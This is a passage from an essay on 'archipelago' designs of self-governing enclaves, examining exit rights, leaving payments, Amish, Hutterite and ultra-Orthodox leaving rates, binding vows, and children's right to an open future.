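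Courts also have trouble deciding who has left whom when a group splits. Judges in the United States refused to hear similar claims from Hutterites because they would have had to rule on a religious dispute. Canadian judges usually ask what the property was meant for when the group acquired it, and the answer can go against the majority. In 1926, after a Lutheran congregation voted 35 to 7 to join a different synod, an Alberta judge gave all the property to the seven. Under a rule like that, if most members of an enclave changed their religious views, a court could treat them as having left their own town. A fixed payment to each person who leaves would avoid the problem, since officials would need to know only that the person had left.

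### Somewhere to enter

A woman with an education, savings and a valid passport still can't leave if nobody will let her in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own, but it gives nobody the right to enter another, except through asylum. An archipelago design widens this gap because most of its communities choose their members. Forty enclaves might each turn the same woman away for a reason they are entitled to have, such as her religion or her lack of a trade, leaving her stuck even though none of them wronged her.

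Older theories avoided the difficulty by assuming that there was empty land. In *Rights of Exit*, Green cites John Locke's view that a man who had not expressly bound himself to a government could give up his land there and join another commonwealth, or found a new one with others in a vacant place. Michael Otsuka, whose archipelago has stronger conditions than Kukathas's, also lets people migrate to uninhabited areas. Baccarini and Perhat report that he thinks moving between his communities need involve no greater loss of personal ties than moving from London to Manchester. The comparison may hold for distance, but someone who moves to Manchester finds the same language, schools and laws, and her family still speaks to her.

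Without empty land, a design can offer three kinds of destination.

The simplest option is a neutral city that admits everyone, like the capital in Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*. Hanna could go there tonight without any other community's agreement. The city would need housing and work for however many people came, and its costs would rise whenever conditions in a large enclave worsened. It might not suit Hanna, though. If she is still devout and left only because of the marriage, she may want a religious town with better rules for women. And if the only open city belongs to the overarching authority, people who have fallen out with that authority have no refuge, so two or three open cities with separate governments would be safer.

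A second possibility is to require other enclaves to admit people. Hanna would then have more choice, and no single city would carry the whole burden. But a strict duty would undermine the purpose of an archipelago design. A women's community could not refuse men, and if a commune of 60 had to take in 30 newcomers, its original members might be outvoted within a few years. A limited duty is easier to defend. Each enclave could either accept a small quota of leavers of its own choosing or pay towards housing them elsewhere. The authority could also ban agreements between enclaves to refuse one another's leavers. Such agreements would end the competition for members that Nozick relied on, much as employers can hold down wages by agreeing not to hire one another's staff.

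The last option is help to found a new community, like the free ships in Alexander's story. This suits a faction that has lost an argument and wants to go on living together, as the two sides of the Hutterite split did. It doesn't help one young woman who has to leave before Saturday. A new community also needs land, which the neighbours may not want to sell. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Communal Properties Act Case* describes a 1955 Alberta law that required groups such as the Hutterites to get the province's permission before buying land for a new colony. Alberta also once required new colonies to be at least forty miles from existing ones. Opponents argued that the law was really about religion, which only the federal parliament could regulate, but Canada's highest court unanimously upheld it as a law about land. Alberta has since repealed it, but an archipelago could block new communities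 in the same way, through planning rules that don't mention beliefs.

An open city has to come first, because it is the only one of these options that works for someone leaving alone and in a hurry. Quotas and help with founding new communities would give more choices to people who can wait.

### A share or a fund?

Leavers also need money, and the way they get it affects the people who stay. In an invented example, a colony of 100 adults holds 4 million in common, so an equal share is 40,000. If the law gives every leaver a share and two people leave in a year, the colony owes 80,000, which it might be able to borrow. If 30 leave after a quarrel, it owes 1.2 million.

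On paper this is fair, since the remaining 70 adults still have 2.8 million, or 40,000 each. But colonies hold their wealth in fields, barns and machinery, and may have to sell land quickly. If a hurried sale brings in only three-quarters of what the land is worth, the colony must sell land worth 1.6 million to raise the 1.2 million. The 70 who stay then have 2.4 million, or about 34,300 each, which is nearly 6,000 less than before. Members who see this coming have a reason to leave early, as depositors do when they doubt a bank. The colony could instead pay 120,000 a year for ten years, but then the leavers would have only a small part of their money in the first months, when they need it most.

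Shares also depend on the colony's wealth rather than on what the leaver needs. Someone who leaves a rich colony gets 40,000, while someone who leaves a colony with a tenth of the wealth gets 4,000, although both have to pay the same rent outside.

Suppose instead that every adult in every enclave pays into a common fund, which gives each leaver 17,000 for the first year. If 2% of adults leave each year, the cost per adult is 2% of 17,000, or 340. (Real communities lose members at very different rates, so an actual fund would have to base its charge on experience.) In an archipelago of 100,000 adults, there would be about 2,000 leavers a year, and the fund would pay out 34 million. If our colony then lost 30 people in a year instead of two, the fund would pay an extra 476,000, less than 5 per adult across the archipelago, and the colony would not have to sell any fields.

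The fund pays a leaver less than half of what a share in this colony would bring, and it pays the same to someone who has worked there for forty years as to someone who has worked there for two. A parent who leaves with three children needs more than 17,000, so the fund would have to add something for each child. The payment must also go directly to the leaver, and only once she is outside. Otherwise, a husband or an elder could take it from her. Still, with the fund, Hanna would know how much she will get, and she could offer it to a community that was hesitating to take her in.

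### Who pays?

Devout members may object that a common fund taxes them to help people abandon the faith. For some this is a real burden on conscience, and the authority should acknowledge it. Baccarini and Perhat accept that no society can let everyone live fully by their conscience, and aim for one in which people can do so fairly. By that standard the charge seems acceptable, because it costs a believer 340 a year and doesn't change her worship, household or town. The same fund would pay for her to leave a secular enclave for a religious one if she ever wanted to.

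One could charge each enclave according to how many people leave it, much as many American states charge employers more for unemployment insurance if those employers dismiss more workers. This would give leaders an incentive to treat people well, but also an incentive to stop them from leaving, and it is usually easier to frighten someone into staying than to reform a town. A flat charge avoids the second incentive.

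If the fund pays everyone who leaves, though, an enclave can get rid of troublesome or expensive members at other people's expense. The natural answer is for the enclave to pay when it expels someone and the fund to pay when someone chooses to go. But leaders could avoid paying by claiming that an expelled member chose to leave. In the Lakeside case, the colony insisted that Hofer had expelled himself, and Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted this in her dissent at the Supreme Court of Canada, calling his departure freely chosen. The fund should therefore pay the person at once in either case and argue with the enclave afterwards about who ended the membership, so that nobody has to wait for rent money.

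Some people may leave too easily. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* gives the example of parents who use a community's excellent schools and then move somewhere cheaper, and it proposes an extra tax on them. The tax addresses a real problem, because a community can't keep good schools if families pay for them only while they use them. But the overarching authority would itself be making it more expensive to leave, and a careless version of the tax would fall on the wrong people. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for what their higher education had cost the state, and the charge fell most heavily on Jews trying to leave for Israel.

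Sending the tax to UniGov, as Alexander suggests, does not help a woman who has fled persecution, because she pays the same amount. It would be better to base the tax on who chose the benefit. The parents in his example chose the schools as adults, knowing the price, and taxing them is reasonable if they moved in and out within a few years. Their children did not choose, and neither did Hanna, so nobody should bill them for their upbringing. Even the parents should be able to leave first and pay later out of their income. If they had to pay before leaving, a community could trap people by charging enough for its schools.

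## How many people leave closed communities today, and how do they fare?

An open city and a leaving payment will do little if hardly anyone wants to go, and Alexander suspects that few would. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, he points out that Americans can buy a fairly cheap passport and move to any country that will take them. Canada is next door, equally developed and mostly English-speaking, and many Americans prefer its policies, yet almost nobody goes. Moving to another state is easier still, but few people do it for political reasons, apart from those in the small Free State Project, which gathers libertarians in New Hampshire. Alexander thinks property, jobs, friends and family keep people where they are.

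The Amish, the Hutterites and ultra-Orthodox Jews, who live by strict rules of their own inside liberal states, are a better guide to what Hanna would do than Americans who dislike their taxes. But none of these groups governs a territory as an enclave would. Someone who leaves one keeps her citizenship and can still call the same police, so leaving an enclave would probably be harder.

### The Amish and the Hutterites

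The Amish are a Christian group in North America who limit their use of cars, telephones and other technology. They decide in their late teens or early twenties whether to join the church, and those who leave after joining lose more than those who never join. A young man who never joins sees less of his family and gets less help from them. If he joins and then leaves, the church excommunicates and shuns him, which can cut him off completely.

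Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, studied the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio. They used its 1993 directory, in which parents reported what had become of their grown children. Of 3,768 adult children, 8.3% were no longer Amish, and the rate had dropped steeply over time:

| Year of birth | Men who left | Women who left |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
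| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The oldest group has only 181 people, so its figures are rough. The youngest people in the table were already 25, and most leavers go before then, so later departures are unlikely to close the gap. Some people recorded as leavers may have been living in other Amish settlements, because the researchers counted a child as non-Amish if the parents gave no status and the directory did not list the child. In another large settlement, Elkhart-LaGrange in Indiana, the share who left fell from about 18% to 5% over a similar period, but men there were about twice as likely as women to leave.

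Cory Anderson, who worked on a newer population study, told Penn State that about 85% of people born Amish remain Amish and that even fewer seem to have left in recent years. Losses range from under 6% in the more traditional families to about half in the most progressive, according to MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, estimate that directories miss perhaps 10% of the Amish, including many of the stricter groups. If those groups do lose fewer children, a national figure based on directories will slightly overstate how many people leave.

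Evidence on the Hutterites is thinner. According to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, the researcher John Hostetler documented a 98% retention rate into the 1970s. The first detailed census, which used a 2024 directory, found 58,392 people in 544 colonies but did not count those who had left. Steven Nolt, whose centre carried out the census, says that fewer stay now and thinks that Hutterites resemble other traditional groups such as the Amish, but he gives no figure. In *The Nine*, a reply to a book by nine former members, a resident of a North Dakota colony says that many people leave but some come back.

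### Ultra-Orthodox Jews

Israel has much better data, because its ultra-Orthodox population, the Haredim, is large and the state's statisticians ask about religion. *Trends in Joining and Leaving the Ultra-Orthodox Sector* (Regev and Gordon, 2021) gave the first reliable national estimate. Its English abstract, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews*, puts the leaving rate at 13.3% among people aged 20 to 64, or about 53,400 people. The rate was 5.4% among Hasidic Jews and 26.4% among Sephardi Jews, whose families mostly came from the Middle East and North Africa. Many Sephardi leavers probably had parents who became ultra-Orthodox as adults, so some were returning to a way of life like their grandparents'.

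Women left only slightly less often than men, but they left later. The institute suggests this is because communities punish women more harshly, so women hide their intentions and wait. About 28% of leavers left as minors. Roughly a fifth of all leavers now call themselves "very religious", and some may still live in ultra-Orthodox neighbourhoods. Without that fifth, the leaving rate would be about 10.6%.

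Out for Change, an Israeli charity founded by former Haredim, published a newer study in February 2025. Tercatin reports in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* that the researchers used a representative government survey, which asks adults how religious they are now and how religious their home was when they were 15. Of those born in Haredi homes between 1997 and 2001, 12.5% no longer called themselves Haredi, compared with 8.9% of those born between 1982 and 1986 and about 7.5% of those born in the two decades before that. The youngest group has had the least time to leave, so the real increase may be larger.

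American figures are less precise. Pew Research Center (2021) surveyed 5,881 adults and found that 67% of those who grew up as Orthodox Jews were still Orthodox. But only about 60% of Orthodox Jews in the United States are Haredi, according to JNS's *Pew survey shows shift in affiliations of young American Jews*, so the third who left must include many people from more moderate homes. Small surveys reach too few leavers to be useful. Pew Research Center's *4 facts about religious switching within Judaism in Israel* reports that under 1% of the 591 Jewish adults interviewed in 2024 had grown up Haredi and left, which is about five people. None of these surveys gives a leaving rate for Britain.

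### What happens to people who leave

The Geauga directory records only whether each child was still Amish, not how those who left fared. Nearly all the evidence on that question is about former Haredim.

Yehuda Moses, one of the people in Tercatin's article, was 25 when his grand rabbi excommunicated him for criticising a collection that took money from poor families to build a synagogue. He had been taught so little science that he believed prayer alone could cure illness. He took university courses, but the gaps in his schooling kept him from earning a degree, and he eventually became a bookkeeper.

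His experience is common among men. *Migration Without a Passport* (Inbar, Levy-Zohar and Loef, 2025), an interview study for Israeli welfare agencies, found that men who finish their education in Haredi schools typically lack the English and mathematics they need for higher education and many jobs. Women face fewer such formal barriers but often struggle for money. In the Out for Change study, 58% of former Haredi men worked in low-skilled jobs, compared with 33% of current Haredi men and 35% of other men. Among leavers, 54% were satisfied with their finances, compared with 73% of people who were still Haredi. The share of people in their twenties who could cover their monthly expenses was 12 percentage points lower among leavers than among their non-Haredi peers, but there was no such gap among older people. This pattern supports concentrating help in the first years after leaving, although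 it comes from comparing people of different ages rather than following the same people over time.

Family ties often survive. Out for Change surveyed 1,206 former Haredim in 2024, and only 10% had no connection with their parents. Among those who had left in the past two years, 36% described the connection as close, compared with 40% of those who had left ten years earlier. Inbar and colleagues report that most leavers go through a temporary or lasting estrangement. Both findings can be true, since some leavers may have reconciled with their parents before the survey.

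Army records suggest that people who leave Haredi communities can lose their families' support early on. The Jewish Press (2021) reports that the army recognised 32% of the Haredi-school graduates who enlisted in 2017 as lone soldiers, a status for soldiers without family support. Many Haredi families oppose enlistment, however, so these recruits may have lost more support than other leavers.

Government and charity figures on leavers' mental health differ widely. In the government's data, 25% of former Haredim reported loneliness and 29% depression, much like other Israelis. In the charity's own survey, the figures were 75% and 66%. A charity that helps leavers will probably hear from many who needed help, and the charity acknowledges in its report that its sample may not be typical. Leah Bloy, a doctoral researcher at the Hebrew University who took no part in the study, suggests instead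 that Haredim tell government interviewers less about their troubles. Researchers could test this by putting the charity's questions anonymously to people from the government's random sample. Until then, 66% is not a reliable estimate of how many leavers are depressed, and 29% may be too low.

A survey of 781 former ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, the United States, Canada and Britain likewise found them vulnerable to depression and anxiety. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Leaving A Demanding Religion Can Mirror the Psychological Challenges of Migration*, time away from the community did little to ease the adjustment, and leaving with a partner helped only slightly. If so, some people who leave will need companionship as well as a year's rent. The survey covered only people who had left, so it cannot show how much of their distress came from leaving and how much from whatever made them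 leave.

### Three explanations of a low leaving rate

Suppose that 5% of the people who grow up in an enclave leave it. Its leaders may say that the other 95% are happy. But perhaps many would like to go and cannot face the loss, or perhaps their upbringing has left them unable to want anything else. All three explanations predict the same 5%, so the rate alone is no evidence for any of them. They do make different predictions about what would happen if something changed:

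| What changes, or what researchers do | Members are content | Leaving costs too much | Upbringing has shaped their wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers begin to receive money and housing | Little effect | More adults leave within a few years | Little effect on adults |
| Children begin to learn about other ways of life | Little effect | Little effect unless they also gain useful skills | More of those children leave once they grow up |
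| Researchers question adults in private | Few want to go | Many want to go | Few want to go |

Through private interviews, researchers can find people who want to leave but stay because of what they would lose. They cannot use interviews to distinguish contentment from the effects of upbringing. To do that, they have to study a generation that grew up knowing more than its parents did.

Geauga comes close to such a test. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of Amish men there who farmed fell by about half, and many took factory jobs, often beside people who were not Amish. Young women commonly worked outside the community before they married. Young people therefore saw more of the outside world at the age when they had to choose whether to stay, and fewer of them left. Greksa and Korbin think these young people could better judge both ways of life and mostly preferred their own. This is evidence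 against the idea that the Amish stay only out of ignorance. But some may have stayed because American life had changed so much that leaving had become harder. Factory work also made staying easier, since a factory worker needs only a few acres to graze his horses, while a farmer needs 40 to 60.

The Israeli figures point more towards the difficulty of leaving as a reason people stay. Out for Change's head of research, Adar Anisman, says that about 13% of those born to Haredi families between 1957 and 1961 left, and that leaving became harder and rarer as the community closed itself off from the 1970s onwards. The Israel Democracy Institute found the lowest rates among people born in the 1970s. They were in their twenties when ultra-Orthodox society was at its most prosperous, before the state sharply cut its subsidies in 2003. Leaving has risen in the generations since. If attachment to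 the community did not depend on circumstances, the rate of leaving should not have followed those circumstances so closely. However, the cuts made staying less attractive without making leaving any easier, and there were other changes in the same years, including the spread of the internet and the arrival of charities for leavers.

In Geauga, at least one younger child left in 15% of families whose firstborn stayed Amish, compared with 60% of families whose firstborn left. An older sibling who has left can show the younger ones that life outside is possible and give them somewhere to stay, which would make leaving easier. But siblings also share parents, and a few households lost most of their children, so something about the home may have driven them all away.

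Hutterite history suggests that money is not the only thing that keeps people from leaving. People who leave a colony have no more claim to its property now than in the 1970s, yet fewer stay. Silence may also keep people in. One of nine former members who wrote a book together told WUWM (2016) that all of them had felt the same about colony life without telling one another. These nine are hardly typical, but where nobody admits to wanting to leave, each unhappy member may think she is the only one.

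The best test would be to choose some enclaves by lot and introduce a leaving payment there a few years before the others. If many more adults then left those enclaves, cost had been holding them back. Researchers would also have to count the people who returned, since someone who tries life outside and comes home gives better evidence of being content there than someone who never left.

### Would enough people leave to matter?

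People move more readily when they have less to lose. Between 14% and 20% of Geauga children born from 1928 to 1957 moved to another Amish settlement. They kept their faith, nobody shunned them, and they could always move back. Greksa and Korbin had no data on their motives but suspect that many wanted cheaper land or a congregation with stricter or looser rules. Alexander's doubt therefore seems soundest for moves in which people give up a great deal and gain little. People would probably move more in an archipelago with several similar enclaves near one another than in one where every border separated two ways of life.

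High birth rates are a bigger problem for the hope that the threat of departures will make leaders govern well. Amish families have about five children on average, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*. If 15% leave, a couple still has more than four children who stay, and the community doubles in a generation. Its leaders can lose every unhappy teenager without feeling pressure to change a rule. The residents Moldbug describes as customers would have to leave in far larger numbers to put pressure on such a ruler.

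Escape does not depend on numbers in this way, and it costs little to provide when few people need it. About 3,000 people a year leave ultra-Orthodox society in Israel, which has more than 1.3 million members, including children. Even if only a third of those members were adults, about 0.7% of adults would leave each year. A common fund that paid each leaver 17,000 would then cost each adult about 120 a year, rather than the 340 in the earlier example, although the payment would probably persuade more people to leave.

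## What may an adult sign away on joining?

Hanna was born in her enclave and never agreed to its rules. Most archipelago designs, including the one in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, are written for an adult who reads a charter and agrees to it.

Suppose Tomas, a 34-year-old accountant, wants to join a religious enclave on an island. The charter asks him to get up at four, give up music, hand over his wages, obey the abbot, read no outside news and stay for life. He has thought about it and wants to promise all six. The overarching authority has to decide which of these promises the enclave may hold him to if he later changes his mind.

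### Mill on selling oneself

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) thought that people should generally keep their agreements, and that society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves. Yet he approved of the rule that a contract to become a slave is void.

Mill gives two reasons for not letting a man sell himself into slavery. First, society leaves a man's choices alone partly because choosing something suggests that he finds it desirable, or at least bearable. If he can stop at any time, his carrying on is further evidence of this. A man who has sold himself cannot stop, so his still being there a year later doesn't show whether the life suits him. Second, we let people dispose of their own lives for the sake of their liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all his future liberty in a single act, so Mill concludes that freedom cannot require that a person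 "should be free not to be free".

Tomas's first four promises pass this test. If he gets up at four for twenty years, and could have caught the boat on any of those mornings, he probably still accepts the rule. The promise to stay for life fails because it takes away his freedom to leave, which made the other promises acceptable. Mill argued elsewhere that people judge their own interests best from experience, and somebody who binds himself for ever has to judge before he has that experience, as Tomas would after two weekends on the island.

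Mill thought the reasoning applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any agreement, except a contract about money, should leave people no freedom at all to withdraw.

### Is it paternalist to refuse a binding vow?

Mill also held that a person's own good is never enough to justify compelling him, a claim the philosopher Gerald Dworkin examines in *Paternalism*. If Tomas sincerely wants to make a promise he cannot break, and the authority refuses because he may regret it, the authority seems to be overruling him for his own good.

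The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the view of personal sovereignty behind this objection. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, on this view, a person's life belongs to him, including its later years, and he may give up nearly all his rights over it. Later regret does not count against his choice. Young people may know that older smokers tend to wish they had never started and still choose to smoke because it suits their self-image, and their own likely regret is no reason to overrule them. Courts likewise don't cancel a debt because the borrower has grown wiser. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, separates freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. If the authority refused the vow, Tomas would have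 more options at fifty because he had been denied this decision at 34.

According to LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, the libertarian Robert Nozick argued that a consistent ban on aggression would make slavery contracts between consenting adults valid. David Ellerman pretended to agree in a 1982 article, under a pen name taken from the unknown author of a 1760 antislavery pamphlet. In *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)*, he explains that he wanted to show how superficial the usual liberal arguments are. Liberals allow people to rent themselves out to an employer, so they need a reason for forbidding them to sell themselves.

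They have a fairly good one, which is that an employee can walk out. Courts in liberal countries may make her pay for breaking her contract, but they generally will not order her back to her desk, whether she signed for a week or for thirty years. (Soldiers are an exception, since states do imprison people who desert before their term is up.)

Refusing to enforce Tomas's vow arguably doesn't compel him to do anything, since he can still stay until he dies. In an ordinary state, where the abbot may not use force himself, that would nearly settle the matter. But an enclave has its own police, so the authority must also forbid them to bring Tomas back. A follower of Feinberg will say that Tomas gave the abbot the right to have him brought back when he signed the vow, and that the authority is now cancelling that right for Tomas's sake.

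The authority does better to admit to a little paternalism. Arneson defended Mill's absolute ban on paternalism in 1980, but in his essay on Feinberg he calls such bans fanaticism. A seat-belt law takes away very little of a person's control over his life, while a theocracy that dictates every important choice takes away nearly all of it. A rule that lets Tomas live as a monk until he dies, and denies him only the power to have himself brought back by force if he leaves, is close to the seat-belt law.

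A rule against signing away the right to leave would also stop people from binding themselves in ways that can be useful. An alcoholic might want an alcohol-free enclave to keep him for a month even if he begs to go. The authority could allow that for a short period fixed in advance, with an outside doctor who can end it.

### Trial periods, notice and vows for life

In Arneson's account, Feinberg protects a choice only if it is voluntary enough, and the standard rises with the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of undoing it. Pressure, factual mistakes, strong emotion and haste all make a choice less voluntary. Several of these may apply to a recent convert who has heard about the island only from its recruiters, so there is a reason to make him wait.

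| Kind of promise | If Tomas changes his mind | What the enclave gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable at any time | He leaves that day | Members who want to be there | People who relied on him may suffer |
| Vow after a trial period | He leaves freely during the trial | Members who know the life | No help if he changes his mind later, unless the vow is revocable |
| Notice before leaving | He leaves after a month, say | Time to replace him | Leaders can spend the month pressing him to stay |
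| Irrevocable vow | He has to stay | Certainty | Nobody can tell whether he still accepts the life |

A waiting period is much easier to justify before a vow than before a departure, because it delays someone who wants to join instead of holding someone who wants to leave. In Catholic religious orders, a novice normally spends at least a year in the order and three more under temporary vows before making permanent ones. Even after permanent vows, the police in a liberal state will not bring back a nun who leaves. The Daughters of Charity, founded in France in 1633, renew their vows every year, which shows that a demanding community can last for centuries without permanent vows.

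*On Liberty* cites the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought promises of personal service should bind only for a limited time. Mill found this too simple. Someone who encourages others to rely on his promise in making plans owes them something, and he owes more to any children involved. Mill thought these duties should weigh heavily in deciding whether withdrawing is right, but should have little effect on the legal freedom to do so. If Tomas keeps the island's accounts and a loan falls due on Friday, perhaps he ought to stay until Saturday. The abbot may tell him so, but may not lock the boathouse to keep him there. Mill's exception for money also needs a limit, because a penalty of everything Tomas will ever earn would in practice stop him from leaving.

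### When the charter changes

Hope and Ludlow's *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) proposes communities that run on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep so that nobody can secretly alter them. Members accept the rules through "smart contracts", which are agreements written as computer programs. Because anyone can read these contracts before joining, a community might argue that members who find it expensive to leave should have expected that. Hope and Ludlow reply that some people are born into a community, others join under economic or political duress, and the rules may change after a person joins.

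Suppose that in Tomas's sixth year the islanders vote, 80 to 20, to forbid letters to relatives. He agreed to the voting procedure when he signed, but he could not foresee everything it might produce. His signature is therefore weaker evidence of his consent the further the rules move from the ones he read. In company law, shareholders who oppose a merger can often make the company buy them out at a fair price. An overarching authority could likewise give members a year after any major change to leave on the terms they joined under.

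Smart contracts also complicate Mill's remedy, which relies on courts refusing to enforce a bad agreement. A program can withhold a leaver's savings without any court's involvement. Hope and Ludlow acknowledge that a community could lock assets in this way but leave open whether general rules should forbid it. To prevent this, an authority would have to check the contracts before anyone signed.

### May Tomas give up the news?

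Alexander would let the enclave decide how much contact it has with the outside, but Hope and Ludlow would not let it keep its members in ignorance. They accept that people can give up many things, as a Puritan community might give up music. But they ask how someone who has never heard music could understand what he was giving up, and suggest that members must be able to step outside for a while and see how others live. Their main argument is that nobody can forfeit the right to leave, and since people cannot use that right without knowing of alternatives, nobody can forfeit access to that knowledge either.

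They test this with the hypothetical case of a voluntary slave. Even he would keep his right to basic education, to information about his own government, and to visit other communities, at least virtually, as a free person. He might also have to post a deposit large enough for him to start again elsewhere. They recognise that this is no longer really slavery. They find it harder to judge the case of someone who takes a pill that makes him resist learning about other ways of life. They lean towards giving people the means to undo such choices, even if this somewhat burdens the community.

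The argument is weaker for Tomas than for someone born on the island, because he already knows the outside world. But if he stops reading the news, his knowledge will slowly go out of date, and after twenty years he may not know what a room costs or whether the open city still takes everyone. He therefore needs access to current, practical information more than to every newspaper. A monk can choose to ignore the news all his life. His exit is threatened only if he gives the abbot authority to refuse him news when he asks for it.

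Alexander's rule against unwanted broadcasts may be compatible with this, since an enclave could be protected from them while each adult kept the right to ask for information privately.

Hope and Ludlow allow communities to "spin" the outside world, even to portray it as depraved, because no neutral authority could say what a balanced picture would be. That is reasonable for opinions about city life, but it does not cover a mother whose husband falsely tells her that she would lose her children if she left. The authority knows its own rules on custody, tickets and leaving payments, so it can correct lies about them without judging anybody's way of life.

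### The symmetry problem

Leaders may answer that outside influence will destroy the community. Hope and Ludlow point to Hasidic Jews, Mormons, Quakers and Mennonites, who have all survived among neighbours with different morals. But this list leaves out the groups that dissolved. In an enclave of 300 people who speak a rare language, that language may disappear within two generations if every child watches television in the majority language, even if no family wants that to happen.

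Aggarwal, in his section of Ramsahoye's essay, calls this conflict the symmetry problem. A community that fears absorption will naturally close its borders, filter information and control what its members encounter. These measures also trap members, suppress dissent and prevent people from learning morally from other ways of life. If the community removes them to free its members, it risks absorption again. A central authority might impose such barriers, but they could also spread without one, as each community shuts itself off to survive. Aggarwal thinks a workable middle ground exists only if communities can defend themselves selectively, and he considers it an open question whether they can.

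Advanced AI could make both dangers worse. Ramsahoye worries about propaganda fitted to each person's psychological weaknesses and about AI systems that screen every message crossing a border. He still thinks reliable defences are the only way to let people and ideas move freely without one culture taking over. His view fits Aggarwal's argument only if the defences can stop manipulation while letting through personal messages, such as a letter from a sister.

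A community can often keep out unwanted influences without cutting its members off from outside information. For example, it can ban advertising on its streets and still keep its telephone lines. The conflict is hardest to avoid where just knowing that a pleasant town exists next door would lead members to empty the enclave. There the member's claim to that knowledge should win, since a community that survives only because its members don't know they could leave cannot say that they have chosen it.

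### A private channel and time outside

One selective defence is to filter public media but guarantee a private channel. The island could control its screens, shops and library, while the authority kept one room where any adult could read anything, telephone anyone and speak to an official. But neighbours can see who goes in, so if only six of the island's 400 adults used the room in a year, everyone would know who had doubts. Requiring every adult to spend an hour there each year, with the option of praying if they wanted no news, would prevent this because a visit would no longer reveal anything.

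People would learn more by periodically spending time outside. In a month on the mainland, Tomas could look for work, see what rent costs and find out whether he misses the island. If he then came back, that would count for more than his signature. A virtual visit is cheaper, but it wouldn't show him whether anyone would hire him. Even a month there in person could mislead him if someone else paid for his lodging, and a mother whose children had to remain on the island would hardly be free to stay away.

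A compulsory month outside would also violate the conscience of a nun who had vowed never to leave her convent. The authority could require the month only once, before a member takes a lasting vow, and afterwards offer it to each member in private every few years. Leaders might still punish those who accepted, but they would find it harder to identify doubters if members also used the month for ordinary reasons, such as seeing a dentist or visiting a brother.

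## What do children need who never chose the community?

Tomas, the accountant who wanted to join an island enclave, could read its charter and decide not to join. Hanna's youngest sister, Ruth, never had that choice because she was born in the enclave. She is ten, and its rules give her one more year of school. Nobody has asked her whether she accepts those rules, and few people would consider a ten-year-old bound by her answer.

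An enclave can rely on its members' signed consent for about one generation. If 200 adults sign a charter and have children, many of the community's adults thirty years later will never have signed it. After seventy years, hardly anyone living under the charter will have chosen it.

The enclave's leaders may reply that parents agreed on their children's behalf. But parents make decisions for children as guardians, and a guardian can't usually commit a child to something for life. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) argues that people may hold rights over a child only if this is in the child's best interest, which leaves parents with fewer rights than most people suppose. Leaders may also say that Ruth will consent later, by staying as an adult. Weinstock's objection to treating staying as consent is stronger here, because by then the enclave will have determined how well she reads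 and whom she knows.

The Amish partly accept that children have not chosen their community, because they let young people decide for themselves whether to be baptised into the church. But a community that does this still controls a child's upbringing for the sixteen or more years before the decision.

### Feinberg's right to an open future

Joel Feinberg argued that adults should have nearly unlimited authority over their own lives. In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", he asked what this implies for children, who will later be adults. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* explains and criticises Feinberg's answer.

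Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Other rights, such as the free choice of a religion, require a capacity that small children lack. Feinberg argues that a child nevertheless holds these adult rights "in trust". Other people must save them for her until she can use them, and can violate them before then. A two-month-old baby can't walk, but anyone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to walk down the street. The bioethicist Dena Davis, who developed the idea, gives sterilising a child as another example. Feinberg calls these rights, taken together, the right to an open future. If he is right, the enclave wrongs Ruth on the day it ends her schooling, although she may not feel the loss until she is Hanna's age.

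How much the right demands depends on how one reads it:

| Reading | What adults owe a child | What Ruth could claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The chance to become someone who can make her own decisions | Care, and enough teaching to reason for herself | Hardly anyone denies it, so it settles few disputes |
| Moderate | A reasonable range of skills and options as well | Reading, arithmetic, the language used outside, a way to earn a living | Somebody has to say which options matter |
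| Strong | As many options as possible | Every lesson that anyone can afford | Parents could hardly decide anything |

Feinberg wavers on how many options a child's education must keep open. In one passage he wants education to send the child out "with as many open opportunities as possible", and in another he objects only to closing "certain key options". Most later writers take the second, more moderate view, although Mianna Lotz, in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child’s right to an open future*, finds philosophers far from agreement about what the right requires.

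The usual objection is that every upbringing closes options. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. Graeme declines its offer to baptise his baby daughter, so she can never join. Shamina takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Both parents have permanently closed an option, and neither has wronged their child. Enclave leaders can add that a girl who grows up in a secular city will probably never feel as at home in their faith as someone raised in it.

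Millum also doubts that Feinberg has proved there is such a right. The example of the legs is persuasive partly because the baby already has a right not to be mutilated. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A small child isn't yet making the decisions that her adult rights will protect, so Feinberg needs a further argument to show that those rights constrain her parents today. Millum finds the moderate reading plausible but says Feinberg offers no way to work out which options belong on the list.

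An archipelago design can supply part of that list. It permits strict rules on the ground that people can leave, so every child has to reach adulthood able to leave. She needs to read, to speak a language that people use elsewhere, to know that other places exist and to have some prospect of earning a living. Music lessons and a third language don't belong on the list, however good they are. A devout community could provide all of this and stay devout, and its parents could go on teaching their faith, as Feinberg expected parents to do. (An upbringing can also shape what a child will want as an adult, which is a harder problem.)

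### The Amish and high school

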